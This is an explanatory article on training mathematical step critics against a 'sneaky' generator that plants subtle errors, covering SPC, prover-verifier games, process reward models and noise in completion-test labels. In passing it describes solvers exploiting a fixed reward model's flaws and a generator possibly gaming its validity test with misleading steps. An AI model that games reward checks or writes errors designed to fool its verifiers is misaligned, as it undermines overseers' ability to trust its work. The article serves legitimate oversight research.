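# Self-play between sneaky-step generators and step critics in mathematical reasoning

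## Why train a step critic with an opponent

A step critic is a language model that takes a mathematical problem, the beginning of a written solution and the next step, and judges whether that step is correct. Training one requires many reliably labelled steps, some correct and some incorrect. One way to get them is to train the critic against a second model, the sneaky generator, which rewrites correct steps so that they are subtly wrong. The critic then judges the rewritten steps. Both models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets up this contest between two copies of the same model.

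### Steps and final answers

Language models do better at mathematics when they write out their working. A step is a unit of that working, usually a paragraph, that a reader can judge given the problem and the steps before it. Those earlier steps are called the partial solution, and the model that writes the full solution is called the solver.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses as an illustration a problem in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, and x = 14. If the solver multiplies out carelessly and writes 5x = 6x − 7, the next step, x = 7, follows from that line, and so would anything built on it, but the answer is wrong. A longer solution has more places for a slip like this, and one is enough to make the answer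 wrong.

A computer can catch the wrong answer by comparing 7 with 14, but the comparison doesn't show where the solution went wrong. Solvers also sometimes reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Individual steps have no answer key, and some are hard to label right or wrong because a step can be true without advancing the solution, or technically valid but misleading.

The standard tool for judging steps is the process reward model, or PRM, which gives each step a correctness score, usually without a written explanation. Researchers typically make one by supervised fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing language model on steps paired with labels until it reproduces the labels. Lightman and colleagues compared a PRM with a model trained only on final answers. For each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, each model picked the best of 100 solutions. The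 PRM's pick was right 72.9% of the time and the other model's 63.8%. Taking the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency, scored 61.3%.

Unlike a PRM, a critic writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that writing the analysis lets the model reason about the step and gives the reader something more useful than a number. Some evidence supports their view. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing PRMs mostly fail to generalize to problems harder than those in the two standard training sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and that they perform worse than language models prompted to act as critics.

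### Where step labels come from

One way to get step labels is to pay people for them. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had a model derived from GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems, and asked labellers to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before starting on the main batch, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of a 30-question test. Such a modest pass mark suggests that the judgement is hard even for people hired to make it. The labels were also too expensive to collect a second time to test design choices, so the team used its largest PRM to label steps in those experiments.

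One of those choices comes close to the idea of an opponent. A PRM learns little from labels on obvious errors, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but scored highly with the current PRM. It then retrained the PRM on the new labels before selecting the next batch. In the stand-in experiments, labelling solutions selected this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. However, the method can only find mistakes that the solver happens to make.

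Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled solution steps without human labellers. They had a language model continue the solution from each step several times (eight, for their training data) and scored the step by the fraction of continuations whose final answer matched the answer key. They also tried a cruder rule, which calls a step good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. They found that the PRM performed about equally well with either rule, and used the cruder one for training because its yes-or-no labels fitted a standard language-model pipeline. Judging a step by its continuations in this way is called a completion test.

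Labelling steps this way takes a lot of computing time, because every step of every solution needs its own set of continuations. The labels are also noisy. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that the automatic labels were right for 86% of them with four continuations per step, and for fewer with more continuations. Even so, a PRM trained on these labels did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their dataset being four times as large, and partly to the fact that PRM800K's labels describe the mistakes of a GPT-4 model, while the solutions in the test came from LLaMA models.

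The mismatch is the more serious of the two problems because it means step labels go out of date. *Math-Shepherd* used its PRM to choose among 256 solutions written by Mistral-7B, a small open model, for each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM's choices were right 37.3% of the time, against 35.1% for self-consistency. *Math-Shepherd* then trained Mistral-7B further with rewards from the same PRM, which stayed unchanged. The solver improved, but the PRM's choices were now right 41.1% of the time, against 42.3% for self-consistency. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to the original PRM no longer being good enough for the stronger solver. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which a solver trained against a fixed PRM learns to exploit the PRM's systematic flaws and collects reward without reasoning any better.

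*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) prompted Llama-3-70B, an open model, to insert errors of six types into correct solutions, and trained a separate detector for each type. The model that inserted the errors got no feedback from the detectors, so it could not make its errors harder as the detectors improved.

In 2026, researchers were still looking for ways to avoid the cost of human step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these labels as expensive and hard to scale. It proposes rewarding a model only for judging whole solutions correctly, in the expectation that the model will learn to check steps in the process. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions other work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools, which are software that checks reasoning mechanically.

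### The sneaky player

The idea of training a checker against a dishonest opponent predates SPC. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took it from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Its game has a powerful, untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. The verifier is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes" whatever the truth.

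In one of their examples, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it. A good verifier is complete, meaning some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one. Anil and colleagues proved that the game leads to complete and sound verifiers when the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds, but that if the prover commits first, its best policy is to send nothing informative. The most relevant result for step critics comes from their experiments, where verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

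Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They prompted one large model to act as either a helpful or a sneaky prover. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones. The verifier was a much smaller model, with roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute in the main runs. At the start of each round, they trained the verifier afresh on a mix that included solutions from earlier provers, so that tricks that had worked before would tend to stop working.

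The verifier in this game gave each whole solution a single score, and a solution counted as correct based only on its final answer. Kirchner and colleagues also had a different aim. They wanted legibility, meaning solutions that a person can follow and check, and had found that ordinary training reduces it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a plain-language account of the same project, reports that people under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from a model heavily trained only for correct answers.

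By the end of training, the game had helped the helpful prover get many more problems right than the untrained model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the untrained model's. The verifier also became harder to fool. In each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a wrong solution that would pass, and its errors grew subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 75.

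The game improved accuracy only about half as much as training on correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at 60% of problems solved with the game and 80% with correct-answer training. To avoid this loss, they leave the solver alone and train a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. In their own small experiment, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the original way. They ran no tests with human readers, so it is unknown whether people find the translations easier to check. SPC avoids the loss more simply, because its game trains the critic and the sneaky generator and leaves the solver unchanged.

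Kirchner and colleagues suggested in passing that their sneaky prover could be useful for training critics. Their evidence that its errors fool people is thin. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain why they did worse on the later ones. They also found that a verifier as large as its prover did not become more robust from round to round. They suspected that a prover so similar to the verifier can anticipate its mistakes, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. This concern applies directly to SPC, because its two players start as copies of one model.

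This work is motivated by scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose output they cannot check unaided. Finding a strong solver's errors already takes expert labellers, as Chen and colleagues point out, and fewer people will be able to do it as solvers improve. Many proposed remedies assume that telling a good solution from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. If a critic picked out one doubtful step and explained the doubt, a person would have a single claim to examine instead of a whole solution. Training against an opponent gives the critic practice on the errors it tends to miss.

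The method does not fully match this motive. Both the Kirchner game and SPC need problems with known final answers, which the work that people most need help checking often lacks. Kirchner and colleagues expected their approach to matter less where such answers are hard to get. SPC's experiments compare the critic with existing human labels and measure its effect on solvers, but they do not test it with people who are trying to check something.

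### The game in outline

Self-play means training a model against copies of itself. AlphaZero learned to beat the best human Go players this way, without studying human games. SPC applies self-play to single reasoning steps, after an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning that still uses the human labels in PRM800K. A solver writes out solutions to a problem, and the program picks a random step from one that reached the right answer. The sneaky generator rewrites that step to contain an error. The solver then continues several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one, and the rewrite counts as a valid sneaky step only if it makes the solver much less likely to reach the right answer. The critic receives valid sneaky steps mixed with ordinary correct ones, and writes a short analysis and a verdict for each. If it catches the error in a sneaky step, the critic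 is rewarded and the generator penalized; if it accepts the step, the generator is rewarded and the critic penalized. Chen and colleagues then retrain both models on the results and use the updated models to gather data for the next round.

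## How the two players are prepared

Both players in SPC start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba with about 7.6 billion parameters. Without further training, this model is a poor critic. Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,341 pairs of steps from PRM800K, each with one correct and one incorrect step. It rejected 81.6% of the incorrect steps but also 75.9% of the correct ones, so it caught most errors largely because it rejected most steps of either kind.

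Reinforcement learning can't easily repair this on its own, because it strengthens behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. If a generator almost never writes a wrong step that could pass for a right one, there is nothing to reward. Chen and colleagues therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, giving each copy worked examples of its role. Call the input of an example x and the desired output y. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the examples:

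−log π_θ(y | x)

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly y after reading x, so a smaller loss means the model has become more likely to reproduce the example. Chen and colleagues go through the examples three times in batches of 64, or about 600 updates for the generator and 1,000 for the critic. They also add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, to keep training stable.

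### Learning to make mistakes

The sneaky generator reads a problem, a partial solution and the correct next step. It explains what the correct step does, picks one of five error types, describes how to introduce an error of that type, and writes the wrong step between two markers. The critic receives only the wrong step, without the plan behind it.

Chen and colleagues list the five types, with examples, in the instructions given to the generator every time. The last column of the table shows each type applied to the fraction problem from the previous section, in which x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and the numerator x is 14.

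| Error type | Examples in the instructions | On the fraction problem |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error | Systematic counting error; incomplete list of factors | The fraction equals 2/5, so its numerator is 2 |
| Calculation error | Wrong simplification or factorization; substitution error | 2(3x − 7) becomes 6x − 7 |
| Misunderstood conditions | Using only part of a condition; misreading what the problem asks for | The denominator becomes 3x + 7 |
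| Wrong rule, formula or property | Misidentifying prime numbers; misapplying a property of complex numbers | Cross-multiplying gives 2x = 5(3x − 7) |
| Wrong approach | Incomplete solution | Trying numerators from 1 to 10, finding none that works, and concluding that there is no answer |

The error types overlap. Taking the numerator to be 2, for example, could count as a logical error or as a misreading of the problem. This matters little for the game, because the generator's reward doesn't depend on labeling its error correctly. The list mainly gives the generator more kinds of error to try than slips in arithmetic.

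The generator's training examples come from PRM800K. For many partial solutions, this dataset contains two alternative next steps, one that a labeller marked correct and one marked incorrect. Chen and colleagues gave both steps to GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger OpenAI model, and asked it to write out how someone could turn the correct step into the incorrect one. They also told it to hide that it had seen the incorrect step in advance. Then they removed the incorrect step from the input, so that in each example a model reads a correct step, works out how to spoil it and arrives at a particular mistake. They collected 13,000 of these examples.

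A solver made each mistake in these examples while trying to solve a problem, and a person then marked it as wrong. This is an advantage over asking a model to invent errors, as *FG-PRM* did. The mistakes are also likely to be harder to spot than average, because Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their labellers wrong solutions that had fooled an earlier PRM.

Some of the 13,000 plans are probably contrived. The solver that wrote the incorrect step was not altering the correct one and may have been taking a different approach, in which case GPT-4 had to invent a way to get from one step to the other. Chen and colleagues did not compare their generator with one that writes the wrong step directly, so it is unclear how much the plan helps.

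Imitating GPT-4's examples makes the generator good enough to begin self-play, but it is still weak. When Chen and colleagues ran the completion test on the starting generator's rewrites, only 21.5% lowered the solver's chance of success enough to count as valid sneaky steps.

### One extra digit

In one exchange that Chen and colleagues print in full, the problem is to convert 1011001 from base 2 to base 4. Each base-4 digit, 0 to 3, corresponds to two binary digits, so the partial solution splits the binary number into pairs, starting from the right. This gives 1, 01, 10 and 01, which are 1, 1, 2 and 1 in base 4. The correct next step joins these digits and concludes that the answer is 1121, which is 89 in decimal.

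The generator's plan includes the words "I will use Error Type 2: calculation error" and proposes a wrong simplification at the point where the solution combines the digits. The rewritten step gives the result as 11121. This differs from the correct answer, 1121, only by an extra 1 in a row of 1s, but in base 4 it equals 345, which is nearly four times too large.

The critic receives the problem, the partial solution and the rewritten step, but not the original step, so it has to work out the right number from the pairs. Its reply describes the step's purpose and points out that the digits should combine to 1121, but the solution has 11121. The critic ends with the verdict "Incorrect" and wins this exchange.

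"Calculation error" is a loose name for a copying slip. A reader who counts the digits can easily catch it, because seven binary digits make four pairs and four pairs can't produce a five-digit number. The example shows the format well but gives little evidence of how subtle the generator's errors can be.

### Learning to judge a step

The critic first summarizes the reasoning in the partial solution, then examines the last step, and finally gives a one-word verdict, "Correct" or "Incorrect", between markers that a program can find. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so an analysis written after the verdict could not influence it. Chen and colleagues explicitly forbade putting the verdict first when they prepared the training examples. They also specified that an unfinished solution is not an error in itself, and that the critic need not solve the whole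 problem to judge one step.

To get examples of good critiques, Chen and colleagues used a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it answers. Reasoning models had done better than ordinary models as critics on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error. The team chose a small one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1. They gave it a mix of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K and asked for a critique of each.

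The drafts were long and full of second thoughts, and many did not end with a clear verdict in the format that Chen and colleagues had asked for. A program can't check a critique against a label if it can't find the verdict. Long, wandering critiques are also hard for a model to imitate after brief fine-tuning, and they are slow to write, which matters because a critic that guides a solver has to write one for every step of every solution. So Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, another large OpenAI model, rewrite each draft as a brief critique in the three-part format. They then compared the verdicts with the human labels in PRM800K and threw out the critiques that disagreed.

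About 21,800 critiques passed the filter, 9,400 of correct steps and 12,400 of incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues had started with an equal mix of correct and incorrect steps to keep the critic from favoring one verdict, so the filter seems to have removed more critiques of correct steps. That would fit the drafting model's results on PRM800K's test problems, where it recognized 75.5% of incorrect steps but only 67.3% of correct ones. The imbalance in the remaining data is mild, and the trained critic leans only slightly towards rejection. On the same test, it rejected 74.2% of incorrect steps and accepted 67.8% of correct ones, so it was far more balanced than the model it started from.

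This filter has a weakness because it checks only the verdict. With just two possible verdicts, a critique with bad reasoning has a good chance of reaching the right one, and the critic then learns from the bad reasoning too. A later paper on judging models, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), addresses this problem by adding a reward for the reasons a judge gives, separate from the reward for its decision. It also describes DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a second checker penalizes the first for reporting flaws that do not exist. SPC has no such check, either in this first stage or in the game that follows, where the critic's reward again depends only on its verdict.

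### What the words add

If a PRM's score is wrong, nobody can tell why. A written critique can be wrong too, but it leaves something to inspect.

Chen and colleagues give an example from ProcessBench. The problem asks for positive integers n and k₁ to kₙ whose sum is 5n − 4 and whose reciprocals add up to 1. The solver tries n = 1 and correctly finds that k₁ = 1, but then wrongly rejects this solution, even though 1/1 = 1. The initial critic accepts the solver's step on the grounds that the denominators must be distinct. The problem has no such requirement, and a single denominator couldn't violate it. The mistake seems to come from the solver's partial solution, which mentions Egyptian fractions (sums of distinct fractions with numerator 1). The false premise is easy to spot in the critique. After two rounds of play, the critic rejects the same step for the right reason.

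Writing may also make a judge more accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that generate text handle unfamiliar data better than those that only classify. SPC's results allow a rough check, because one of the PRMs Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, also learned from PRM800K's labels but does not generate text. The table compares it with the starting critic, before any self-play, and with the two models the critic came from. DeltaBench contains solutions by reasoning models, whose working is much longer than anything in the critic's training data. Each figure is the average percentage of steps the model judged correctly, on tests with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so guessing would score 50.

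| Model | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained as a critic | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which drafted the critiques | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a PRM | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| SPC's starting critic | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |

The critic is about one point ahead of the PRM on ProcessBench and behind it on the other two tests. These results suggest that writing an analysis does not by itself make a model more accurate. However, the PRM started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing an analysis. The PRM's average on DeltaBench is also misleadingly high, because it accepted nearly every step and caught only 26.8% of the wrong ones, while the critic caught 64.0%. That difference matters more than the average when the model is used to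 guide a solver.

Shortening the critiques may have made the starting critic less accurate. It matches the drafting model on PRM800K, the source of all its training examples, but scores more than four points lower on ProcessBench, where the solutions come from twelve language models. The wandering reasoning that GPT-4o cut from the long drafts may have helped make them accurate. The gap could equally come from training on one solver's steps, and Chen and colleagues ran no experiment to separate the two explanations.

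Written critiques also help train the critic. It can write several different critiques of the same step, and some may reach the right verdict while others don't. Reinforcement learning can then favour the analyses that led to the right verdict, which gives the critic more to learn from than if it output a single number.

### The claim of no manual annotation

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues describe SPC as "eliminating the need for manual step-level annotation". This claim is too strong, but it remains in the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the introduction, they correctly say that the game needs no "additional human annotations".

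No person judged steps during the two rounds of self-play, which produced about 13,000 new training examples for the critic. Chen and colleagues commissioned no new step labels at any stage, so repeating the process with newer solvers costs less.

Both players learn from human labels before the first round. Each of the generator's 13,000 examples is based on a pair of steps, one that people had labeled correct and one they had labeled incorrect. For the critic, human labels determined the mix of steps and which critiques were kept. The remaining examples use at most about 48,000 labels, or 6% of PRM800K, and filtering out critiques used some more. That is still far more than most research groups could afford to collect. The plans and critiques that the starting players imitate all come from three other models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the distilled R1.

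Supervised fine-tuning, which used human labels, improved the critic more than self-play, which did not, on all three benchmarks. On ProcessBench, fine-tuning raised the critic's score by 8.0 points, and the two rounds of self-play together added another 6.9. The gains were 6.7 and 5.6 points on DeltaBench, and 18.2 and 4.8 on PRM800K, although much of the first gain on PRM800K probably came from correcting the original model's tendency to reject everything. The final critic also stayed close to the starting one, because Chen and colleagues produced it by training the starting critic on the data from both rounds, with a penalty for moving too far away from it.

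SPC can fairly be described as a way to get more use out of an existing set of human labels. PRM800K covers the mistakes of a single GPT-4 model, and self-play lets the critic train on steps from other solvers without more human labelling.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the game could start without any human labels, but nothing in the design rules it out. The completion test could in principle supply pairs of correct and incorrect steps, and its results could replace the human labels used to filter critiques. The starting players would then learn the noise in those automatic labels, which the game might correct or amplify.

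Other projects have dropped step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from labels on final outcomes. The model in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* is rewarded only for judging whole solutions, but it also writes a verdict on each step. This can work only if the overall verdict depends on the steps.

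*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) goes further by using neither step labels nor an answer key, yet reports results competitive with PRMs trained on expert labels. The method needs a base model that can already make meaningful judgements of correctness. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rejected three quarters of the correct steps it saw, might not qualify. Like SPC, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) claims to do without step labels. Its generator learns by altering the reference solutions supplied with the MATH dataset, so the method also relies on a source of steps known to be correct.

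Chen and colleagues have released the critic's fine-tuning examples, its training data from both rounds, the three sets of test steps and a script for the reinforcement learning. The starting critic's weights are available under the permissive MIT licence, according to Hugging Face's *SPC-Critic-0* page, and the final critic's weights are also public. With these, anyone can read the critiques to see how often a correct verdict rests on bad reasoning, or retrain the starting critic into the final one. The release notes list no weights or training data for the generator. Repeating the self-play, with or without human labels at the start, would first require building a new generator from the instructions in the paper.

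## Testing that a rewritten step is really wrong

The sneaky generator sometimes fails to produce an error. It may only reword the original step, or write something true that takes the solution in a different direction. Labelling such a step as wrong would train the critic to reject correct mathematics, so the rewritten steps need an independent check. Chen and colleagues chose the completion test because they considered human labelling too laborious and judgement by another language model too biased.

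### Two sets of continuations

The test starts with a solution that reached the right answer. The solver that wrote it completes it N times from the original step and N times from the rewritten step, with the same steps before each. A program checks the final answers. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none from the rewritten step do. They then count the original step as correct and the rewritten step as a valid sneaky step.

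Suppose the generator writes 5x = 6x − 7 in the fraction problem. A solver that continues from this line without correcting it gets the wrong answer every time, so the program accepts the rewritten step as wrong. If the solver corrects the line in even one continuation, the program drops the pair.

*Math-Shepherd* tested each step separately and called it wrong if no continuation succeeded. But every continuation can also fail because the problem is too hard for the solver. SPC's comparison makes that explanation much less likely, because the solver must usually succeed from the same point when given the original step.

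### Choosing the problems

The problems come from the training split of PRM800K. Three solvers write the solutions: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues mixed model families and sizes to vary the style of the steps.

Each solver first writes four solutions to every problem. If all four are wrong, the program drops the problem for that solver, since a rewritten step can't lower a success rate that is already zero. A problem is medium if one or two solutions are right, and easy if three or four are. Medium problems supply about 90% of the data and easy ones about 10%, because Chen and colleagues expected little benefit from problems the solver already handles well. Each solver then writes 16 solutions to each of its medium problems, while the easy ones keep their original four. From every solution with the right answer, the program takes one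 step and gives it to the generator.

These choices probably favor steps that come after the hard part of a problem. On a medium problem, the solver succeeds about half the time or less when it starts from scratch, but it must succeed at least 75% of the time from the original step. The critic may therefore get less practice on early decisions, such as how to set up a problem, than on the work that follows.

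### How far to trust a zero

The solver can fail several times in a row by chance. If its true probability of success after a rewritten step is p, and the continuations are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The table gives this probability for three values of N.

| True success rate after the rewrite | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
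| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

If the solver succeeds from a rewritten step a quarter of the time, that step would still be judged wrong almost one time in three with four continuations, but only one time in a hundred with 16.

The number of completions SPC used is unknown. Chen and colleagues write only "N times" in the paper, and the instructions for their released code cover training and evaluating the critic but mention no script for the completion test. Four would fit the 75% threshold (three successes out of four) and is also the number of solutions they used to grade the problems, but eight or 16 would fit the threshold equally well.

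Even if N was only four, the condition on the original step gives some protection. Suppose a rewrite is harmless, so that the solver has the same chance p from both steps. The pair passes only if at least three continuations succeed from the original and all four fail from the rewrite, which has probability

[4p³(1 − p) + p⁴] × (1 − p)⁴

This peaks at about 2.3%, when p is near 0.4, so luck can't explain most of the starting generator's 21.5% pass rate.

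The condition helps much less if the rewrite is correct but makes the problem harder to finish. If it cuts the solver's chance of success from 90% to 25%, the pair passes 30% of the time with N = 4. More continuations would reduce this risk, but they would also reject more real errors. An error that the solver recovers from one time in ten passes the test 66% of the time with four continuations and only 19% with 16. More continuations would also take more compute. At a pass rate of 21.5%, each valid sneaky step takes about 37 continuations with N = 4 and about 150 with N = 16.

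Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ran into the same problem when they looked for the point at which a solution becomes unrecoverable. They ran four to 16 continuations from many points in long solutions by two Qwen3 reasoning models. Often no continuation from a point succeeded, but the success rate was sometimes higher later in the same solution. They therefore count a solution as lost only from the point where the measured rate falls to 10% or less and stays there. SPC has no later measurement that could reveal a misleading zero.

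### Errors that a solver survives

Solvers often recover from real mistakes. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a solution that factorizes 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and then treats 481 as prime (it equals 13 × 37). A PRM trained on completion labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. They attribute such scores to solvers that correct a mistake later and still reach the right answer, which gives the faulty step a good label.

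When the solver still reaches the right answer after a rewritten step, SPC drops the pair rather than labeling the step "correct" for the critic, so the critic only loses some training examples. The errors in those examples may be less useful, since an error that the solver corrects is probably easier to spot than one it carries through to its final answer. The generator is affected more, because its training treats every rewrite that fails the test as a failure, including those that contain a real error.

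### True steps that lead nowhere

The opposite mistake is more harmful to the critic. Suppose the generator replaces the useful step in the fraction problem with a list of trials that correctly shows no numerator from 1 to 10 works. A capable solver might carry on to 14 or go back to algebra, but a weaker one might conclude that the problem has no answer. If the weaker solver did this every time, the test would label a true step as incorrect, and the critic would be rewarded for rejecting it.

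Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trace this problem to the use of completion tests, which measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, as a stand-in for checking whether the step is correct. That chance depends partly on what the solver does next, whereas correctness depends only on the step and what comes before it.

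Such mislabelled steps can make up a larger share of the generator's wins than of its valid sneaky steps. A good critic tends to accept a correct step, and the generator wins if the test has labelled that step wrong. Suppose 5 in every 100 valid sneaky steps are actually correct. The starting critic accepted 67.8% of correct steps on PRM800K, so it would accept three or four of these five. Chen and colleagues report that it accepted about 21 of every 100 valid sneaky steps overall, so about a sixth of the generator's wins would come from correct steps.

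The generator could in principle learn to exploit this by writing correct steps that mislead the solver. Its pass rate on the completion test rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over the two rounds of play, which could mean that it got better at writing wrong steps or at writing correct but misleading ones. Chen and colleagues report no check that would distinguish these explanations.

### One solver's idea of wrong

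The result also depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong solver may recover from an error that makes a weaker one fail, so the same rewrite could be valid when Llama-3.1-8B continues it and invalid when Qwen2.5-32B does.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared completion labels with the first errors that people marked in ProcessBench. When the solver seldom solved a problem, its completions tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even from correct steps. Completions can also place the error too late, because a solver can repair errors. For a capable Qwen mathematics model, this happened mostly on problems that the model usually solved. Ding and colleagues conclude that the solver's ability should match the problem's difficulty.

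SPC's selection broadly follows this advice, since it drops problems a solver never solves and limits the easy ones. However, Ding and colleagues found the cleanest labels on problems the solver usually gets right, while SPC takes most of its data from problems the solver gets wrong at least half the time. SPC relies on the 75% condition to remove cases where the solver could not have finished anyway.

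### Wrong steps in right solutions

Steps labelled correct can also be mislabelled, because they come from solutions that reached the right answer, and such solutions can still contain errors.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used labellers with doctoral-level mathematical training. Three labellers marked where each solution first went wrong. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, and it discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. The team lost roughly 30% of solutions during labelling, which suggests that finding the first error is hard even with the reference answer at hand.

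Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH contained a wrong step. On two harder problem sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the rates were 32.2% and 51.8%. The rate rose with difficulty for every model tested.

PRM800K uses MATH problems, so 18.8% is the most relevant of these figures. The share of wrong steps is smaller, because a solution counts as flawed if even one step is wrong. MATH solutions in ProcessBench average six or seven steps. If the first error were equally likely to fall on any of them, about 3% of all steps would be first errors, and about 11% would be either first errors or steps after one. Some of those later steps would be correct, since the solver must have recovered from the error. The rates in SPC's data could be higher, because SPC favours problems that its solvers find difficult.

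The 75% condition does little to remove these steps. It removes steps from which the solver usually fails, but the solver may still succeed often after an error it can repair. Ding and colleagues list such hidden errors among the limits of completion labels, and their method for cleaning the labels does not remove these errors. When a step with a hidden error gets into SPC's data, the critic is rewarded for accepting it.

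### Measured noise in completion labels

Ding and colleagues report that 56.2% of labels were noisy when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of SPC's three solvers, generated eight completions per step. Their comparison with ProcessBench is strict, because placing the first error even one step off counts as a mistake. Their cleaning method, which favours problems that the solver usually solves, reduced the proportion to 19.1%.

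Xie and colleagues compared completion labels, assigned by the *Math-Shepherd* rule, with the human step labels in PRM800K's test set. The two agreed 61.0% of the time when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the completions and 63.1% when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did. Both models are SPC solvers. Across seven Qwen models, agreement never exceeded 67%, far below *Math-Shepherd*'s 86%, although the two checks used different solvers. Neither a stronger solver nor more completions brought the labels close to the human ones. Agreement improved more when another language model discounted continuations that had explicitly repaired the step, reaching as much as 71.0% for the 7B solver.

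Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise in the labels harms the model trained on them. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on three sets of labels. Two sets covered the same 860,000 solutions, one labelled by completion and the other by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acting as a judge. The third was PRM800K, with about 264,000 human-labelled examples. The table gives each PRM's score on the four parts of ProcessBench. Each score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of incorrect solutions in which the PRM found the first error and the percentage of error-free solutions that it accepted.

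| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion test | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on completion labels was the best on grade-school problems and by far the worst on Olympiad-level ones. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 41.3% of sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels did better on average with less than a third as many examples, even though those examples covered only MATH problems.

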